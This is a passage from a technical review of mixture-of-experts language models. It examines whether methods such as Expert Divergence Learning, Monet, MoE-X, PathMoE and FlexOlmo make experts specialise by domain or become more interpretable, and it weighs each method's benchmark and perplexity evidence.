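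Suppose a batch holds equal amounts of code and prose, and a four-expert layer assigns average probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to code and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) to prose. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.19 and the loss is 1.65. If code used only the first two experts and prose only the last two, the divergence would be 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Every expert has an average probability of 0.25 in both cases, so a balancing loss over the whole batch would be the same for both.

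Li and colleagues prove that the total variety in a router's choices is the sum of the variety between domains and the variety within them. Their method increases the variety between domains. If the total stays about the same, tokens within a domain must be routed more alike, so a clearer division by subject could weaken finer divisions, such as the one between names and punctuation.

Researchers trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. The 15B model's average score on seven exams rose from 35.6% to 36.3% with three domain labels, and to 36.7% with 49 topic labels. The smaller models gained 0.7 to 0.8 points with 49 labels. Training the 15B model with these labels was about 2% slower. The exam results are weak evidence, since half of the 15B model's gain came from ARC-Challenge and its MMLU score stayed at 33%, where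 guessing gives 25%. The models also became better at predicting text, which is stronger evidence.

"Specialised" here means that domains have different average routes. The divergence loss rewards this difference, so clearer domain patterns are not independent evidence of specialisation. To test whether the experts differ in function, Li and colleagues shuffled the rows of one layer's router, which sends tokens to the wrong experts, and measured the rise in perplexity. The rise was mostly larger in the models trained with the divergence loss, especially at layer 4 with 49 labels.

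The experts had therefore become harder to swap, but not necessarily because they divided the work by subject, since experts for names and punctuation would also be hard to swap. A direct test of division by subject would be to disable the experts that mathematical text uses most and compare how much the model's performance drops on mathematics and on Chinese.

### Making experts small and activations sparse

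An expert with many neurons has room for many unrelated patterns, and Herbst and colleagues found some evidence that sparser routing goes with cleaner neurons. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, take this idea much further by giving each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. In one version, each layer has 512 input matrices U and 512 output matrices V, and any pair forms an expert:

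Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ · σ(Uᵢ · x)

Here σ is the activation function, and the formula leaves out constant terms. The router scores input and output parts separately and multiplies their weights, so an input part weighted 0.5 and an output part weighted 0.4 make an expert weighted 0.2. A second version splits each expert into left and right halves instead, and generally performs slightly better.

Park and colleagues consider an expert specialised if it responds to a single concept. Their expert for chemical compounds, for example, is active on symbols in HClO, SO₂ and CCl₄. But it is also active on the "F" in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be names for mixtures. The expert may therefore respond to letters in anything that looks like a formula, a narrow role that differs slightly from its label.

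The better version of Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight tests, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion. With five worked examples in each prompt, the averages were 55.0% and 56.7%. Monet computes every input part for every token, even parts with zero weight, so it loses much of the saving in computation that made mixtures of experts popular.

Park and colleagues compared this drop in performance with the drop caused by sparse autoencoders. Replacing the feed-forward outputs of the dense model Gemma 2 2B with an autoencoder's reconstructions lowered its average score from 57.1% to 47.3%. The comparison matters only if the autoencoder has to stay in the running model, and researchers can study its features without keeping it there.

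Park and colleagues report that Monet lets them manipulate knowledge of particular domains and languages, and reduce toxic output, without degrading general performance. This claim concerns what the experts do as well as which tokens they receive. Removing an expert works differently in Monet than in FlexOlmo. Each Monet expert shares its input part with 511 others and its output part with another 511. Switching off one expert blocks its combination of parts, but the weights stay in the model and other experts still use them.

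#### Neurons that track one fact

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, try to make single neurons, rather than whole experts, easier to interpret. They first trained small dense models on written records of chess games and checked how well neurons tracked facts about the board. They averaged the best neuron's F1 score for each fact. A model with 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer scored 0.53. One with a quarter as many scored 0.45, even with a sparse autoencoder that brought it to a similar total size.

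Wider networks may be easier to interpret, but they also have more neurons to pick the best from. This problem also affects the comparison by Herbst and colleagues. Sparser activations usually helped too, although the sparsest models were not always the best.

A mixture-of-experts layer is already wide and sparse, because lining up the neurons of all its experts gives one wide network in which most neurons are inactive. Yang and colleagues' model, MoE-X, makes it sparser in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and its router prefers the experts that should have the fewest active neurons for the token. To avoid running every expert, it estimates the active share from each expert's weights, as if they followed a bell curve:

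active share ≈ Φ(m / s)

Here m and s are the estimated mean and spread of the values in the expert's neurons before ReLU, and Φ gives the probability that such a value is positive. If m/s is −1 for expert A and 0 for expert B, about 16% of A's neurons and 50% of B's should be active, so the router ranks A above B.

MoE-X reached a lower perplexity than GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a dense model from 2019, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much the design would reduce performance in a large modern model. The chess score measures whether some neuron tracks a fact about the board, but it does not test whether the model would play worse without that neuron. Even if each neuron in an expert tracks one clear concept, those concepts may not add up to a coherent specialism.

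### Constraining routes across layers

*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* introduces PathMoE, whose best version uses one router for each block of four consecutive layers. The selected experts can still differ between layers because the hidden state changes, though it usually changes only a little. When the experts in neighbouring layers were matched up, a token's selections overlapped by about 79% on average, compared with 48% for separate routers.

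In a model with 0.9 billion parameters, PathMoE's constraint lowered perplexity from 12.91 to 12.29 and raised average accuracy on eight tests from 47.5% to 49.6%, with almost the same speed and memory use. A model with 16 billion parameters gained about two points over 12 tests. PathMoE also needed no balancing loss.

However, the specialisation is by linguistic function, not by subjects such as law or medicine. The extra overlap also comes mostly from the design, because a shared router tends to repeat its choices whatever the experts do. As a better test of the paths themselves, the study restricted the model to the most common ones after 1.25% of training. The model scored 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, about the same as the 48.7% without a limit. A few hundred paths can therefore be enough for a small model, although about 10²⁹ were possible.

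The study also shuffled the experts at every layer. Perplexity rose by 5,328% with separate routers but only by 237% with PathMoE, which the study takes as a sign of robustness. Li and colleagues, who shuffled one layer at a time, treat small damage from shuffling as a sign that experts are redundant. The sizes of the effects are not comparable across the two tests, but the interpretations conflict. Li and colleagues' interpretation is more useful for anyone who wants to remove abilities, because sending tokens to the wrong experts should do great damage if each ability sits in its own expert. PathMoE may have both more orderly routes and experts that overlap more in what they do.

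#### Pathways that can work alone

Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, count a group of experts as a pathway only if separately trained models use similar groups for the same task, the group still works without the other experts, and different sets of tasks use different groups. They studied small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, rather than language models. Each network has three layers, and each layer contains a small expert, a larger expert and a connection that skips the computation. The networks learned 82 simple cognitive tasks.

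Ordinary training did not produce pathways. Across 20 runs, the average correlation between models in how much they used the larger experts for each task was only 0.03. It rose to 0.71 when the loss penalised the use of larger experts, with a smaller penalty on tasks the model performed badly on.

Even experts with tiny weights mattered. Blocking those with less than 2.5% of the weight cut the ordinary models' accuracy from 98% to about 16%. Cook and colleagues therefore disabled low-weight experts at random during training, with a probability that depends on the expert's weight w:

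probability = 0.8 − 8w, for w below 0.1

An expert with a weight of 0.05 is disabled 40% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.1 or more is never disabled. Models trained this way lost only about 10 points of accuracy when Cook and colleagues blocked low-weight experts, but making the pathways self-sufficient had reduced their starting accuracy from about 98% to about 86%. The pathways separate tasks mainly by how much computation they need, so the result offers a useful test for language models but no evidence that they can separate subjects in this way.

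### Separation and sharing

If experts were cleanly specialised, a developer could trace a bad answer to a few of them, delete knowledge on request, or retrain one part of a model without disturbing the rest. FlexOlmo comes closest to allowing such deletion. Targeted repair also depends on the router, so knowing which expert handles a subject may not be enough to tell a developer what to fix. When Islam and colleagues trained models to follow user preferences, tuning the routers produced most of the gain in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while tuning the experts mattered more in Mixtral.

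Different subjects share grammar, facts and methods of reasoning, which an isolated expert must also learn again or get from another part of the model. FlexOlmo's code expert alone scored 30.0 on MMLU, compared with 57.0 for the public model it started from. The joined model avoids most of this loss, partly by sending many tokens from every domain to the public expert, which acts much like a shared expert. Expert Divergence Learning improved performance, perhaps because it encourages separation but still lets domains share experts where that helps prediction. A partial division also worked better than a strict one in the testbed of eight languages.

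Dividing experts by subject could also make the load uneven when many users ask about the same thing. Li and colleagues found almost no loss of speed when their 15B model generated English, Chinese or mathematical text. But a model of that size fits on one of the chips they used, so the result is weak evidence about models that spread their experts over many chips.

No one has tested whether cleaner specialisation makes behaviour less uniform. FlexOlmo is a good model for testing this because its design meets one premise of the argument about behavioural traits, that training on one domain changes only that domain's expert. An expert trained on Reddit posts and one trained on academic papers could learn different manners, and no joint training would even them out. The published tests of FlexOlmo measure ability, not deference or tone. Researchers could ask FlexOlmo and a model trained jointly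 on the same data about several subjects, with and without a stated user opinion, and check whether the opinion's effect varies more between subjects in FlexOlmo.

If training did separate experts cleanly by domain, some behaviours would be easier to correct and others harder. A developer could make the model less deferential about medicine without affecting its answers about code. But making it less deferential about everything would mean retraining every expert or changing the attention layers they share.
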